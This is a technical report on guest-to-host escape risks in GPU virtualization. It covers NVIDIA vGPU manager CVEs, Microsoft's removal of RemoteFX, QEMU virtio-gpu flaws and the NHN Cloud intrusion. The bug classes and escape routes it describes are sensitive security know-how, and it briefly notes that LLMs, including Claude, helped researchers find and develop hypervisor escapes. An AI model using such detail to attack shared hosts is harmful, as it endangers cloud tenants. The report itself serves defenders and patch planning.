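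Using SR-IOV hardware does not necessarily remove the manager, since NVIDIA's vGPU product for recent cards needs both. Operators need to know whether a host process still interprets messages from the guest, however the virtual GPU appears on the PCI Express bus. Qian's findings about the process apply to KVM, and NVIDIA's versions for other hypervisors may run the plugin with different privileges.

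### The manager's privileges since 2021

NVIDIA's April 2021 release fixed the reported flaws, but fixing a handler does not change the privileges of the process it runs in. Qian's account describes the manager as it was in 2021, so it does not establish whether current releases still run as root, load the main program at a fixed address or have an executable stack.

An operator can check this on a running server through Linux's /proc directory, which shows the user a process runs as, its privileges, whether a system-call filter restricts it, and which of its memory is both writable and executable. These checks are worth repeating after an upgrade because flaws in the plugin were still being reported after 2021. Launchpad's *CVE 2024-0077*, for example, describes one that let a guest allocate resources it was not authorized to use.

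### Moving the manager into open Linux drivers

A larger change is under way in the main Linux kernel. *Introduce NVIDIA GPU Virtualization (vGPU) Support* (Wang, 2024), a set of 29 patches from NVIDIA, would put a vGPU manager inside the kernel. The patches include a "VFIO variant driver", which adds NVIDIA's functions to VFIO. Each virtual GPU uses an SR-IOV virtual function. A separate core driver starts the firmware on the GSP (GPU System Processor), a processor inside the card, and reserves memory and command channels for the virtual GPUs. In NVIDIA's tests on its L40 card, the first version could run one virtual machine with a simple graphics workload.

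In this design, QEMU and the kernel drivers replace the separate root process. That would remove the program that Qian attacked, but the guest in NVIDIA's test ran an existing NVIDIA driver, so other software or firmware must answer that driver's requests. The patches start each new virtual GPU through the GSP and set up a message channel for the host, which suggests that the firmware takes over at least part of the plugin's job. NVIDIA supplies that firmware as compiled code, so part of the path would remain closed to inspection even with open drivers.

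The part in the host kernel is easier to examine. A second proposal from 2025, Wang's *introduce NVIDIA vGPU VFIO variant driver*, gives each virtual GPU a 4,096-byte copy of PCI configuration space. The driver ignores the guest's attempts to change the device's identity, stores changes to the device's address registers in the copy, and passes some other writes to the hardware. It also resets the virtual function before creating a virtual GPU on it. This is much simpler than interpreting dozens of types of message, but the code still has to check every offset and length that reaches it. An error here would be more dangerous than one in a confined process, because the code runs in the kernel.

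NVIDIA's new core driver, Nova, may help because it uses Rust, which checks array bounds and prevents many memory errors unless the programmer opts out. Safe Rust would have stopped the unchecked copy of 2021, though a handler could still leak information or allow an operation it should block. The variant driver in the 2025 proposal was written in C, so the code closest to the guest lacked this protection.

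Splitting the drivers could also reduce the code on the host. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *nova NVIDIA GPU drivers*, the core driver is a base for both the vGPU manager and a separate graphics driver. Wang wrote that cloud and enterprise operators would mainly want a minimal set of drivers for vGPU. A server that doesn't draw its own graphics could then leave out the graphics driver.

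NVIDIA is adding this support in stages. *vGPU Upstream Plan* (Wang, 2025) lists three: start the GSP firmware with vGPU enabled, set up a virtual GPU, then enable the virtual functions and start virtual machines. In July 2026, Wang submitted *boot GSP with vGPU enabled* (Wang, 2026), a set of six patches towards the first stage. They detect whether the card has vGPU mode turned on, tell the firmware to start in SR-IOV mode and reserve the extra memory it needs. The kernel developer Danilo Krummrich (2026) accepted them the next day.

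Linus Torvalds merged the patches on August 21 for Linux 7.3, according to the kernel's *History log of /linux/drivers/gpu/nova-core/vgpu.rs*. The same batch of changes limits how much memory Nova allocates for a message from another processor on the card and makes Nova reject invalid queue pointers. These checks protect the host from faulty or compromised firmware. Nobody can yet test how well the driver handles a hostile guest, because this version can't run one.

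NVIDIA has since posted 13 patches that add a vGPU manager and variant driver to Nova, for use with QEMU and both Linux and Windows guests. Open Source For You's *NVIDIA Adds vGPU Support to Open-Source Nova Driver* reports that the patches are mainly for workstation and data-centre cards, and that Nova is not ready for general use. Until the patches reach the mainline kernel, operators who share NVIDIA GPUs between guests rely on the closed-source manager.

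## Microsoft's withdrawal of RemoteFX vGPU

After Qian's report, NVIDIA patched its vGPU manager and kept selling it. Microsoft had faced a similar problem in July 2020 and withdrew its product, RemoteFX vGPU, instead. RemoteFX vGPU let several virtual machines on Microsoft's Hyper-V hypervisor share one GPU. The feature first appeared in Windows 7, according to *KB4570006*, Microsoft's withdrawal notice. The Windows updates of July 14, 2020 disabled it, and those of April 13, 2021 removed it.

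### From a guest program to the host's driver

RemoteFX was a paravirtual graphics device, in which the guest's driver sent drawing commands to the host. Software on the host carried them out using the card manufacturer's ordinary Windows driver. Unlike in GVT-g and NVIDIA's vGPU, none of the guest's graphics work went directly to the card.

According to Microsoft's *Hyper-V RemoteFX vGPU Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2020), an attacker could run a crafted application in a guest to attack "certain third-party video drivers" on the host, which could make the host run the attacker's code. The attack would require only an authenticated user in the guest, whereas Qian's attack on NVIDIA's manager started from guest root.

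That advisory covers CVE-2020-1032, one of six flaws with the same title. GCVE's *CVE-2020-1036* (2020) lists the others as CVE-2020-1036 and CVE-2020-1040 through CVE-2020-1043. Intruder's *CVE-2020-1036* gives that flaw a CVSS score of 9.0. Microsoft rated exploitation of CVE-2020-1032 "less likely" and knew of no attacks when it published the advisory.

### Why the host could not easily check the commands

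Manufacturers write desktop graphics drivers for programs that run on the same machine. On Windows, much of the driver is a library that each program loads into its own memory. A program may corrupt this library by sending it malformed data, but the program gains little, because it can already run any code in its own process. Only the kernel part of the driver has to withstand hostile programs.

RemoteFX used the same drivers as desktops, but across a security boundary. If a host process loads the driver library and passes it a guest's data, a memory error that was harmless on a desktop can let the guest take control of that process.

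Shaders are an example of how hard such data is to filter. A shader is a small program that runs on the GPU, for example to calculate each pixel's colour, and the driver compiles it into the GPU's own instructions. The host can check that a shader follows the rules of the graphics interface, but a valid shader may still trigger a bug in the compiler. To block every dangerous shader, Microsoft would have had to know about the bugs in other companies' closed-source compilers, and any driver update could add more. Filtering was easier in GVT-g, where the command scanner only had to find the addresses in commands that Intel had designed.

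Microsoft's advisory does not say whether the attacks used shaders, or which manufacturers' drivers were vulnerable.

### Was removal necessary?

Microsoft said it removed RemoteFX instead of fixing it because the flaws were "architectural in nature" and the feature was already deprecated. Microsoft had left it out of Windows 10 version 1809 and Windows Server 2019, and had announced in October 2019 that it was ending development.

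The first reason is only partly convincing, because a memory error in a driver is an ordinary bug that the manufacturer can fix. yack.one's *CVE-2020-1036* links to an NVIDIA bulletin as well as Microsoft's, which suggests that NVIDIA dealt with at least part of that flaw in its own software. The advisories are too brief to show how many of the six flaws could have been fixed this way.

However, the design of RemoteFX vGPU exposed the host's driver to guests. Even if all six flaws had been fixed, an attacker in a guest could still have looked for others in the same drivers, and Microsoft would have depended on each manufacturer to fix them.

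Microsoft could have changed the architecture instead of abandoning the product. For instance, it could have run the driver library in a tightly confined host process, so that an attacker who took over the process would need a second flaw to reach the rest of the host. It could also have moved shader compilation into the guest, although the host would then have had to check the compiled instructions. Either change would have taken substantial work on a product that Microsoft had stopped developing, so the end of development probably mattered more to the decision than the architecture did.

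Removing RemoteFX vGPU protected customers from future flaws of this kind but disrupted existing virtual machines. After the July update, virtual machines with RemoteFX enabled failed to start, as Microsoft (2020) warned in the release notes. Administrators who accepted the risk could turn the feature back on until the April update deleted it. After that, they had to remove the virtual graphics adapter from a machine's settings before the machine would start.

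### The replacements

Microsoft recommended Discrete Device Assignment (DDA), its name for passthrough on Hyper-V. DDA requires Windows Server 2016 or later. For customers on Windows Server 2012 R2 or older, Microsoft only advised against using RemoteFX. DDA was also a poor substitute for customers who needed to share cards, because it gives each guest a whole card. A company running ten virtual desktops on one GPU would have needed ten GPUs to keep them all accelerated.

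With DDA, a crafted shader can still exploit the manufacturer's driver, but that driver runs in the guest, so the attacker only gains control of a guest they already had access to. As with any passthrough, DDA's security still depends on the hypervisor, the IOMMU and the card's reset. Microsoft calls DDA "secure GPU virtualization", which is fair in comparison with RemoteFX but leaves out the risks of giving a hostile tenant a whole card.

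For customers who need to share a card, Microsoft later introduced GPU partitioning, which uses SR-IOV on its servers. The guest again compiles its own shaders. As with other SR-IOV GPUs, the manufacturer's physical-function driver remains on the host, but it doesn't have to process every drawing command.

The 2020 advisory says Microsoft had developed a different platform that was "inherently much more secure". This claim is plausible for attacks on the host's graphics driver, since both replacements move most of the driver's work into the guest. But the replacements rely more on hardware and firmware, which Microsoft can't patch by itself.

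### VMware's SVGA

Other hypervisors still offer paravirtual graphics, partly because it can give a guest a display on a server without a GPU. VMware's SVGA device is one of the oldest examples. The guest's driver puts commands in a queue, and a VMware process on the host interprets them. If the administrator enables 3D graphics, the host must also translate the guest's shaders into a form its own graphics driver accepts. The translator can have bugs of its own, in addition to any in the host's graphics driver, which RemoteFX also exposed to guests.

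In May 2024, VMware disclosed CVE-2024-22268, a heap buffer overflow in the shader code of its desktop products, Workstation and Fusion. An attacker with an ordinary account in a guest could exploit it if the guest had 3D graphics enabled. VMware listed only denial of service as the effect, so this flaw was less serious than those in RemoteFX, but the same kind of input triggered it.

Oracle's VirtualBox has its own version of the device, called VMSVGA. *Escaping the Guest*, by the security company Cyera, describes using large language models to search its code for guest-to-host flaws. Cyera told the models to trace how data from the guest reached sensitive operations on the host, instead of asking them to find bugs, and reported critical vulnerabilities. These do not show that VMware's product is vulnerable, because Oracle and VMware wrote separate code for the same interface.

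### QEMU's virtio-gpu

Virtio-gpu is the equivalent device in QEMU. The guest sends it commands to create images, attach memory to them and show them on a virtual screen. In the basic version, QEMU does this work on the CPU, without the host's GPU driver. An optional 3D mode passes the guest's commands to the virglrenderer library, which translates them for the host's driver. A heap overflow in that library, CVE-2019-18389, allowed a full guest-to-host escape.

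The basic version has had serious flaws too. Wiz's *CVE-2026-3886* describes an integer overflow, with a severity score of 8.8, that lets low-privileged code in a guest gain privileges on the host. An integer overflow happens when the result of a calculation is too large for the space set aside to store it. For example, an image of 32,768 by 32,768 pixels at 4 bytes each takes up 2³² bytes, which a 32-bit integer stores as zero. A program that relied on that number would reserve far too little memory.

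*MAD Bugs*, by the security firm Calif, demonstrates an escape through what is probably the same flaw. Calif used Anthropic's Claude to develop the attack. To read host memory, Claude made QEMU's VNC server, which sends a guest's screen to a remote viewer, display the memory of the QEMU process. Claude worked out this step from a single prompt. QEMU 11.0.0 fixed the flaw in April 2026, but the developers did not add the fix to the stable 10.x releases, which remained vulnerable.

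Another flaw, CVE-2026-63109, arose because QEMU did not check the stride a guest gave for an image against the image's width. The stride is the number of bytes from the start of one row to the start of the next. Suppose a guest supplied a 4,096-byte buffer and described an image 10,000 pixels wide and 10 rows high, with a stride of 4 bytes. QEMU would multiply the stride by the height, get 40 bytes and accept the image. The drawing code would then use the width, and at 4 bytes per pixel it would try to read 40,000 bytes for the first row alone. It would read past the buffer into other data from the host process and draw that data on the screen. The fix in QEMU's *hw/display/virtio-gpu* rejects any stride smaller than a full row.

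Each number was acceptable on its own, and QEMU's check of the total size failed because it calculated the size differently from the code that used the image. Saini (2026), in *virtio-gpu*, reported a related fault in July, in which QEMU accepted a 16 KB image backed by a single byte of memory. A VNC viewer then received neighbouring data from the host process. Many cloud providers let customers view their virtual machine's screen, so a customer might control both the guest and the viewer. The fault needs an optional setting, which limits how many servers it affects.

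QEMU's developers have fixed such flaws one at a time. *Various UI/security-related fixes for 11.1* (QEMU, 2026) includes the stride check and a limit on the memory reserved for 3D commands. In August, Lureau's *Fixes for 11.1-rc* (2026) added checks that reject truncated requests and invalid screen boundaries. This approach suits virtio-gpu better than it would have suited RemoteFX, because QEMU's developers control the code that needs fixing, at least in virtio-gpu's basic version.

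### The September 2026 report to QEMU

AI tools now find these flaws faster than QEMU's volunteers can deal with them. In September 2026, Nasr's *VM guest escape via 9p filesystem exploit* reported a serious bug found with an LLM-based system and asked how to submit about a hundred more. The bug was in virtio-9p, which shares a host folder with a guest, rather than in graphics code. It let an attacker with root in the guest leave the shared folder, access any host file available to the QEMU process and run commands with that process's privileges.

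Nasr described the graphics bug, which was among the hundred, only as an out-of-bounds write in the VGA renderer after a virtio-gpu reset, and said that the additional bugs were unverified and mostly much less serious. The issue is assigned to Christian Schoenebeck, who maintains the 9p code, so the assignment doesn't indicate whether the graphics bug is real. Under QEMU's *Security Process*, developers record a CVE number on the issue and in the commit that fixes it. Until such a record links to the graphics bug, it is best treated as an unconfirmed report rather than a known escape.

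The lead is credible because this code has failed in similar ways before. QEMU can combine virtio-gpu with an older VGA display, and their records of the current screen can differ. In 2018, QEMU developers fixed a case in which virtio-gpu had replaced the screen's memory without notifying the VGA code, which caused a bad memory write after a reboot.

A more recent error involved the VGA code alone. In *vga*, sin99xx found that the code stored the screen's dimensions in the same variables for both modes, in characters for text and in pixels for graphics. If a guest switched from an image of 80 by 25 pixels to a text screen of 80 by 25 characters, the numbers matched, so QEMU did not enlarge the screen's memory and drew the text past the end of it. An earlier fix had corrected the graphics mode but missed the text mode. Neither case is known to be the bug that Nasr found.

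Verification may take a long time. In *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* (2026), QEMU's Bennée dates the surge in reports to about March and says one person filed 120 seemingly valid issues within minutes. About two-thirds of the code has active maintainers, and people paid to work on QEMU focus on the parts exposed to untrusted guests. Nearly half of the open confidential issues are in poorly maintained areas, and developers have triaged these but probably won't fix them.

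Without waiting for the results, operators can remove both virtio-gpu and the VGA device from guests that use a passthrough GPU only for computation. Such guests usually need no virtual display, and without these devices they can't reach this code.

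## NVIDIA's vGPU and driver flaws from 2019 to 2026, and the NHN Cloud intrusion

QEMU's developers fix most flaws in public, so anyone can read the faulty code and the correction. NVIDIA usually publishes a sentence or two about each flaw, with a severity score and a list of affected versions. These descriptions give the type of mistake and its possible effects, but seldom the function that contains it or the guest message that triggers it. They still show that the same few mistakes recur in the vGPU manager.

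### Selected flaws in the vGPU manager

The table lists a selection of the flaws that NVIDIA or a vulnerability database places in the vGPU manager. Each entry up to 2025 illustrates a different kind of mistake, and the 2026 entries cover the January, May and September bulletins. The table omits the three flaws that Qian reported in 2021. A dash marks an unlisted value.

| Published | CVE | Mistake | Worst stated effect | CVSS |
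|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | CVE-2019-5697 | Guest granted access to memory it does not own | Information disclosure | – |
| June 2024 | CVE-2024-0094 | Poor control over how often a guest interacts with the host | Denial of service | 5.5 |
| August 2025 | CVE-2025-23284 | Stack buffer overflow | Code execution | 7.8 |
| August 2025 | CVE-2025-23285 | Guest can access global resources | Denial of service | 5.5 |
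| January 2026 | CVE-2025-33220 | Use-after-free on the heap | Code execution | 7.8 |
| May 2026 | CVE-2026-24182 and CVE-2026-24199 | Driver locks not released | Denial of service | – |
| May 2026 | CVE-2026-24187 | Use-after-free | Code execution | 8.8 |
| May 2026 | CVE-2026-24192 | Faulty number conversion, leading to a heap overflow | Code execution | – |
| May 2026 | CVE-2026-24200 | Use-after-free on the stack | Code execution | 7.0 |
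| May 2026 | CVE-2026-24201 | Out-of-bounds access | Data tampering | 5.8 |
| September 2026 | CVE-2026-47574 | – | – | 9.9 |

Most of these are memory errors. GCVE (2025) describes CVE-2025-23284 as a stack buffer overflow that a malicious guest could cause. The stack holds return addresses, which determine where the program continues after a function finishes, so an overflow there can sometimes redirect the program more directly than one in the heap, where the 2021 overflow occurred. Compilers can add checks that detect stack overflows of this kind, but the description does not indicate whether the manager had them.

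Other flaws involve a missing permission check, so the manager may wrongly grant a request without any memory error occurring. In CVE-2019-5697, the manager could give a guest access to memory the guest did not own. NVIDIA did not specify whether that memory belonged to the host or to another guest. GCVE classifies CVE-2025-23285 as an incorrect permission on a critical resource, which let a guest use a resource that should have been reserved for the host.

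A guest can also cause harm with requests that are individually valid. According to GCVE, CVE-2024-0094 let an untrusted guest interact with the host at a rate the manager did not properly control. If the host needs a millisecond to handle a certain request, a guest that sends a thousand of them a second can keep one processor core busy. Checking each message would not reveal the problem, so the manager also has to limit the rate.

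NVIDIA does not always state where the attacker starts. It often referred to an "untrusted guest VM" or a "malicious guest" in its descriptions from 2024 and 2025, but only to "an attacker" in those of May 2026. GCVE describes CVE-2024-0085 as letting unprivileged users "execute privileged operations on the host", without specifying whether those users are in a guest, which would make it an escape, or already have an account on the host, which would make it an ordinary privilege escalation.

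### The May 2026 bulletin

NVIDIA fixed 14 vulnerabilities in May 2026, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. Tenable's *NVIDIA Virtual GPU Manager Multiple Vulnerabilities (May 2026)* (2026) lists seven of them that affected the vGPU manager.

CVE-2026-24200 is a use-after-free on the stack. A program reuses a function's stack memory after the function returns, so code that still holds the old address may read or overwrite whatever is there now. An attacker who can influence the new contents may be able to take control of the program. NVIDIA rates the attack as highly complex in its record, published by MITRE (2026), meaning that success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. The flaw affected the manager on XenServer, VMware vSphere, Red Hat's KVM, Ubuntu, Azure Local and Windows Server. The US cybersecurity agency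 CISA recorded no known exploitation when it assessed the flaw on May 26.

CVE-2026-24201 is an access outside the bounds of a buffer. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-24201* gives it a score of 5.8 and lists data tampering, denial of service and information disclosure as possible effects. The score is lower because the expected damage to confidentiality and integrity is limited, although attackers sometimes find an out-of-bounds access more useful than the vendor first thought. In CVE-2026-24192, the manager incorrectly converts a number from one type to another, which can lead to a heap overflow. For example, a program might accept a length of −1 because it is below the maximum, then convert it to the unsigned 32-bit number 4,294,967,295.

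Tenable describes two of the May flaws, CVE-2026-24182 and CVE-2026-24199, as letting an attacker "leak held driver locks". Only one thread (a separately running part of a program) can hold a lock at a time, which prevents two threads from changing the same data at once. If a function hits an error and returns without releasing its lock, every other thread that needs the lock waits indefinitely. If several guests depend on the same lock, one guest could stop the others from starting or reconfiguring their virtual GPUs, even though the hardware still works.

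CVE-2026-24197 affects GPUs divided into hardware partitions with Multi-Instance GPU. The software that manages the partitions started with unsafe default settings for routing memory traffic, and changing the partitions could corrupt data or hang the GPU. Hardware partitions therefore still depend on host software to configure them correctly.

CVE-2026-24187, another use-after-free, has the highest score in the bulletin, 8.8. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* lists the affected products as the ordinary Linux display driver, the Linux guest driver and the vGPU manager, along with the Cloud Gaming versions of the last two. NVIDIA may use the same code in all of these products, so one mistake could create several risks. In a guest, an unprivileged program might use the flaw to gain root. On a server that runs containers, a program in one container might attack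 the driver that all of them share. On a vGPU host, the most serious risk would be an attack by a guest, but the advisory does not establish that a guest can reach the faulty code.

### Scoring CVE-2026-24200

A CVSS version 3.1 score combines a value for exploitability with one for impact. Both depend on scope, which is whether the damage crosses into another security domain. NVIDIA rated the scope of CVE-2026-24200 as unchanged, which gives a score of 7.0. Changing only the scope rating would raise the score to 7.8.

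| | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Exploitability** | 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.05 | 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.44 × 0.68 × 0.85 = 1.15 |
| **Impact** | 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87 | 7.52 × (0.915 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.915 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 6.05 |
| **Score** | 1.05 + 5.87, rounded up to 7.0 | 1.08 × (1.15 + 6.05), rounded up to 7.8 |

In the first row, the four numbers after 8.22 are the standard weights for a local attack, high complexity, low privileges and no action by another user. The weight for low privileges rises from 0.62 to 0.68 when the scope changes. 0.915 is about 1 − (1 − 0.56)³, where 0.56 is the weight for high damage to each of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

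NVIDIA's answer is defensible if the manager, which runs on the host, and the host's operating system count as one security domain, because damage to the host then stays within the domain that contained the flaw. It is also defensible if NVIDIA assumed an attacker who was already a user on the host.

For a cloud provider, however, the boundary that matters is between the guest and everything outside it. If an attacker in a guest can use the flaw to run code in a privileged host process, other customers' data is at risk, so "changed" is the better description. NVIDIA did choose "changed" for CVE-2026-24187. According to Tenable, the only other difference between its vector and that of CVE-2026-24200 is its low attack complexity.

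A score of 7.8 can describe either a difficult escape from a guest, as in the right-hand column, or an easy attack in which a host user gains root without crossing into another domain. An operator who patches strictly by score would treat the two alike. On a server shared by hostile tenants, the escape is usually more urgent, so operators should first check which component has the flaw and whether a guest can reach it.

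### The September 2026 bulletin

NVIDIA's bulletin of September 30 was much larger. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) counts 114 CVEs, 98 of them in the display driver, including its kernel code and firmware. It lists 63 of the driver flaws as high severity and 35 as medium. These flaws include out-of-bounds reads and writes, use-after-free errors, integer overflows, type confusion and faulty access control.

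The remaining 16 affect vGPU software, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026). The article's totals for the whole bulletin imply that one of these is critical, 13 are high severity and two are medium. The critical flaw, CVE-2026-47574, is in the Linux version of the vGPU manager and has a score of 9.9.

The 9.9 score suggests that the flaw crosses from guest to host. If NVIDIA used CVSS 3.1, as it did in May, any score above 9.8 requires changed scope, meaning that the flaw's effects cross a security boundary. For a flaw in the vGPU manager, the obvious boundary is the one between guest and host. The score also requires an attack over a network, since local attacks score at most 9.3. This is surprising for software that guests normally reach through shared memory. The attacker may be able to use a remote management service, or NVIDIA may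 have counted a customer who logs in to a guest remotely as a network attacker.

CVE-2026-47574 is therefore probably a guest-to-host flaw, but neither outlet describes how the attack works or where the attacker starts. Providers that share NVIDIA GPUs between customers should patch it as quickly as they would a guest-to-host escape.

Neither outlet explains why the number of CVEs rose from 14 in May to 114 in September. The increase alone does not show that the software became less safe.

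In December, NVIDIA disclosed another serious flaw in its Linux kernel driver. Schock (2026), in *NVIDIA-Linux-Treiber*, describes CVE-2026-65152 as a faulty permission check with a score of 8.8. A local attacker without administrator rights, but with access to the GPU's device files, could change memory shared with the host that should be read-only. Containers that use a GPU normally have this access. A guest with its own driver also has device files, but they lead to the guest's driver, not the host's.

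### Patching hosts and guests

On a vGPU server, the provider usually updates the manager and the host's driver, and the customer updates the driver in each guest. As in 2021, only the host update protects the provider and the other customers from a hostile guest. The guest update protects the customer from hostile programs inside the virtual machine. With a flaw such as CVE-2026-24187, which AhnLab lists for both sides, either party can remain exposed after the other has patched.

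The host update is usually harder to schedule. The driver and manager serve every virtual GPU on the server, so the provider normally has to move the guests elsewhere or shut them down before replacing the software. Moving them requires spare GPUs, which are expensive to keep idle.

The version numbers can also be confusing because NVIDIA maintains several release branches at once. After an earlier bulletin, NVIDIA fixed a flaw in the manager in versions 16.12, 18.5 and 19.2, according to heise's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed*. A server running 18.4 lacked the fix, although its version number was higher than 16.12. Administrators have to compare a server's version with the fixed release in the same branch.

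Customers may also have to wait for other companies to test an update. Dassault Systèmes' *January 2026* (2026) announced on February 10 that the engineering software company had certified all its virtual desktop configurations with vGPU 19.4 in response to NVIDIA's January bulletin. Customers who waited for the certification stayed exposed until then. They needed another update about three months later, because MITRE lists 19.4 among the versions affected by CVE-2026-24200, which NVIDIA fixed on May 19.

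In a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a company asked whether it had to patch Dell GPU servers on a financial customer's closed network, given that the attack was local and the network had no outside connection. The company had no NVIDIA support licence, and Dell had referred it to NVIDIA.

An air gap makes it harder for an outsider to run code on the server, but in a local attack, the attacker can already do so. That attacker could be an employee with an account or a malicious program hidden in an imported AI model or software package. The case for patching is much stronger if different teams or clients share the machines than if only a few trusted administrators can run anything on them.

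Vulnerability scanners can help find servers that still need the update, but Tenable notes that its scanner relies on the version number the software reports and does not test for the flaws. A server may have the new package on disk while still running the old driver, so administrators should also check which version is loaded. A scan also can't rule out that an attacker used a flaw before the update.

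### What NHN Cloud has confirmed

On December 6, 2026, the South Korean provider NHN Cloud disclosed that an attacker had used a flaw in NVIDIA's GPU driver to enter its data centre in Gwangju. *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the site runs AI workloads for about 200 institutions and commercial clients. NHN Cloud had installed NVIDIA's B300 GPUs there in August.

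KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) dates the first known intrusion to about 5:25 a.m. on November 29. The driver flaw gave the attacker access to a container, and NHN Cloud later found malicious code on some hypervisors. Some customers' virtual servers on a compromised hypervisor had communicated with outside systems, according to 每日经济新闻's *英伟达，直线跳水！其GPU被曝重大安全漏洞* (2026). NHN Cloud reported the intrusion to the Korea Internet & Security Agency and began notifying affected customers.

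ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) reports that NHN Cloud responded to the intrusion by blocking the attacker's addresses, isolating the machines used in the attack, disabling the API of a compromised management tool and revoking privileges it believed had leaked. The company also applied security patches but did not specify which ones.

### How the attacker may have reached the hypervisors

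NHN Cloud has not named the CVE or the driver version. It also has not said how the attacker got from the container to the hypervisors, or whether the GPUs involved used vGPU, SR-IOV, passthrough or only containers. Without these facts, the intrusion can't be counted as a proven vGPU escape.

The driver flaw's effect would depend on how the container accessed the GPU. If the container ran directly on a KVM host, it shared that host's kernel and GPU driver, so the flaw could have given the attacker control of the kernel that ran the guests, without involving the vGPU manager. KBY Technologies suggests a route from the container to the host through the shared driver, but presents this as its own interpretation. If the container ran in a virtual machine with a passthrough GPU, the flaw would have given the attacker control of only that guest, and reaching the hypervisor would have required something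 else.

The attacker may also have reached the hypervisors without breaking the isolation between guest and host. Management tools often hold credentials for many servers, and an attacker who found such credentials in the container could have logged in to the hypervisors as an administrator and installed malware. The compromised tool and the leaked privileges make this route plausible, but the attacker could equally have gained access to both after taking over a hypervisor.

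The attacker's starting point is unclear too. 东方财富网's *英伟达GPU驱动漏洞成突破口 韩国云厂商称数据中心遭网络攻击* (2026) calls the container environment "internal", which could mean it belonged to NHN Cloud rather than a customer. Attacking a GPU driver normally requires running code on a machine that uses it, so an outsider would first have needed to rent a container, steal an account or exploit some other service. NHN Cloud has not reported which happened.

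Several published flaws would fit a break-in through a container. ThreatRoundup lists five high-severity bugs from the September bulletin but notes that nobody has established whether the attacker used any of them. CVE-2026-65152 also fits the general description, and NVIDIA disclosed it a day after NHN Cloud's notice. The timing could easily be a coincidence, and Schock reports no connection.

Reports differ on what the attacker took. According to a headline on TechRadar's report, *Hackers used Nvidia GPU driver exploit in NHN Cloud malware hit* (Fadilpašić, 2026), NHN Cloud "says no data stolen". The other accounts support only the weaker claim that NHN Cloud had not confirmed a leak of personal data. That would leave open whether the attacker copied model weights or training data, which may contain no personal data. An attacker who controls a hypervisor can usually read its guests' memory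 unless the guests use confidential computing, and traffic logs may not show what left the server if the attacker encrypted it.

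## SR-IOV virtual functions on AMD, Imagination and NVIDIA GPUs

The flaws in NVIDIA's vGPU manager were in host software that interprets requests from guests. A GPU with SR-IOV needs less of this software because the card itself does more to separate guests. AMD has long promoted this as a security advantage. When it introduced its FirePro S7100X card, AMD (2016) said that its virtualization technology, MxGPU, had "hardware-enforced memory isolation logic", while its competitors used a "software virtualization overlay".

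AMD's *Getting started with Virtualization* lists MxGPU support for several Instinct accelerators for AI and scientific computing, from the MI210X to the MI355X, and for the Radeon PRO V710, a smaller server card for graphics, video and lighter AI work. The host runs GIM (GPU-IOV Module), AMD's driver for the physical function, and each guest runs AMD's usual GPU driver. AMD published the current GIM's source code in April 2025, at first for the MI300X, according to Slashdot's *AMD Publishes Open-Source GIM Driver For GPU Virtualization, Radeon 'In The Roadmap'*. The guest driver is also open source, so outsiders can read the code of both drivers, but AMD supplies the GPU firmware only as compiled code.

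### Creating the virtual functions

When the server starts, the card has only its physical function. AMD's *Host Configuration* tells the administrator to turn on SR-IOV and the IOMMU, stop AMD's usual driver from loading on the host, and load GIM with the desired number of virtual functions. GIM enables them through the physical function's configuration space, which guests can't reach.

Each virtual function has its own requester ID, a 16-bit number. The card specifies an offset and a stride, and the ID of virtual function *n* is:

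physical function's ID + offset + (*n* − 1) × stride

If the physical function's ID is 1,000, the offset is 16 and the stride is 1, the first three virtual functions have IDs 1,016, 1,017 and 1,018. The card must attach the right ID to every DMA request, or the IOMMU will apply another guest's limits.

The register ranges follow a similar rule. If each virtual function has a 512 KB window of registers, the second window starts 512 KB after the start of the first, and the third starts 1 MB after the start of the first. The hypervisor maps one window into each guest.

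By default, GIM creates one virtual function per GPU, so no two guests share a GPU. This resembles passthrough, except that the host keeps the physical function and its driver. For VMware's ESXi hypervisor, AMD (2026) describes how to attach all eight GPUs in a server to one guest in a single step.

### Registers and card memory

Some GPU registers affect every guest, such as those that configure the memory system. A guest's driver may still need to change certain settings in them, so AMD gives it an indirect route through the firmware. The Linux guest driver by AMD (2016) uses it as follows:

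1. The driver writes the new value to one "scratch" register, and the target register's address and the type of operation to another.
2. It signals the RLC, a small processor on the card that runs AMD's firmware.
3. The firmware carries out the operation or returns an error, for example because the address is outside the permitted range.
4. The driver checks for an answer every 10 microseconds, up to 50,000 times, and gives up after about half a second.

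The 20-bit address field indexes 4-byte registers, so it can refer to 4 MB of register space. The firmware has to identify which of those addresses a guest can safely change.

The host tells the guest which groups of registers need this treatment. According to the driver's header file by AMD engineer Liu (2016), some settings instead go through the AMD Secure Processor, a separate processor with its own firmware. A hostile guest can ignore these instructions and try to write to a register directly, so the hardware also has to block direct access. According to a comment in AMD's driver, the hypervisor can block every page of registers except the mailbox, which carries messages to the host. This blocking is optional, so the protection depends on how the provider has configured the host.

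The host also gives each virtual function a share of the card's memory. The hardware must apply these limits to every part of the card that reads or writes memory, including specialized parts such as video decoders.

### Messages and scheduling

To send GIM a request, the guest's driver writes a few numbers to the mailbox registers, marks the message as valid and waits for an acknowledgement. The guest can ask GIM to reset the GPU or report how many memory errors the host has counted. Newer guest drivers can also ask for error logs and lists of faulty memory pages, or send the host a command with its own buffer. Each addition gives GIM more guest-controlled input to check. GIM runs in the host's kernel, so a memory-safety bug there could do more damage than one in NVIDIA's manager, which is a separate process.

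Longer messages go through a reserved area of card memory. The guest normally updates its part every few seconds with details such as its driver version and memory use. Each message's checksum is little more than the sum of its bytes. It can detect accidental corruption, but an attacker can easily calculate the right checksum for a false message, so GIM still has to validate the contents.

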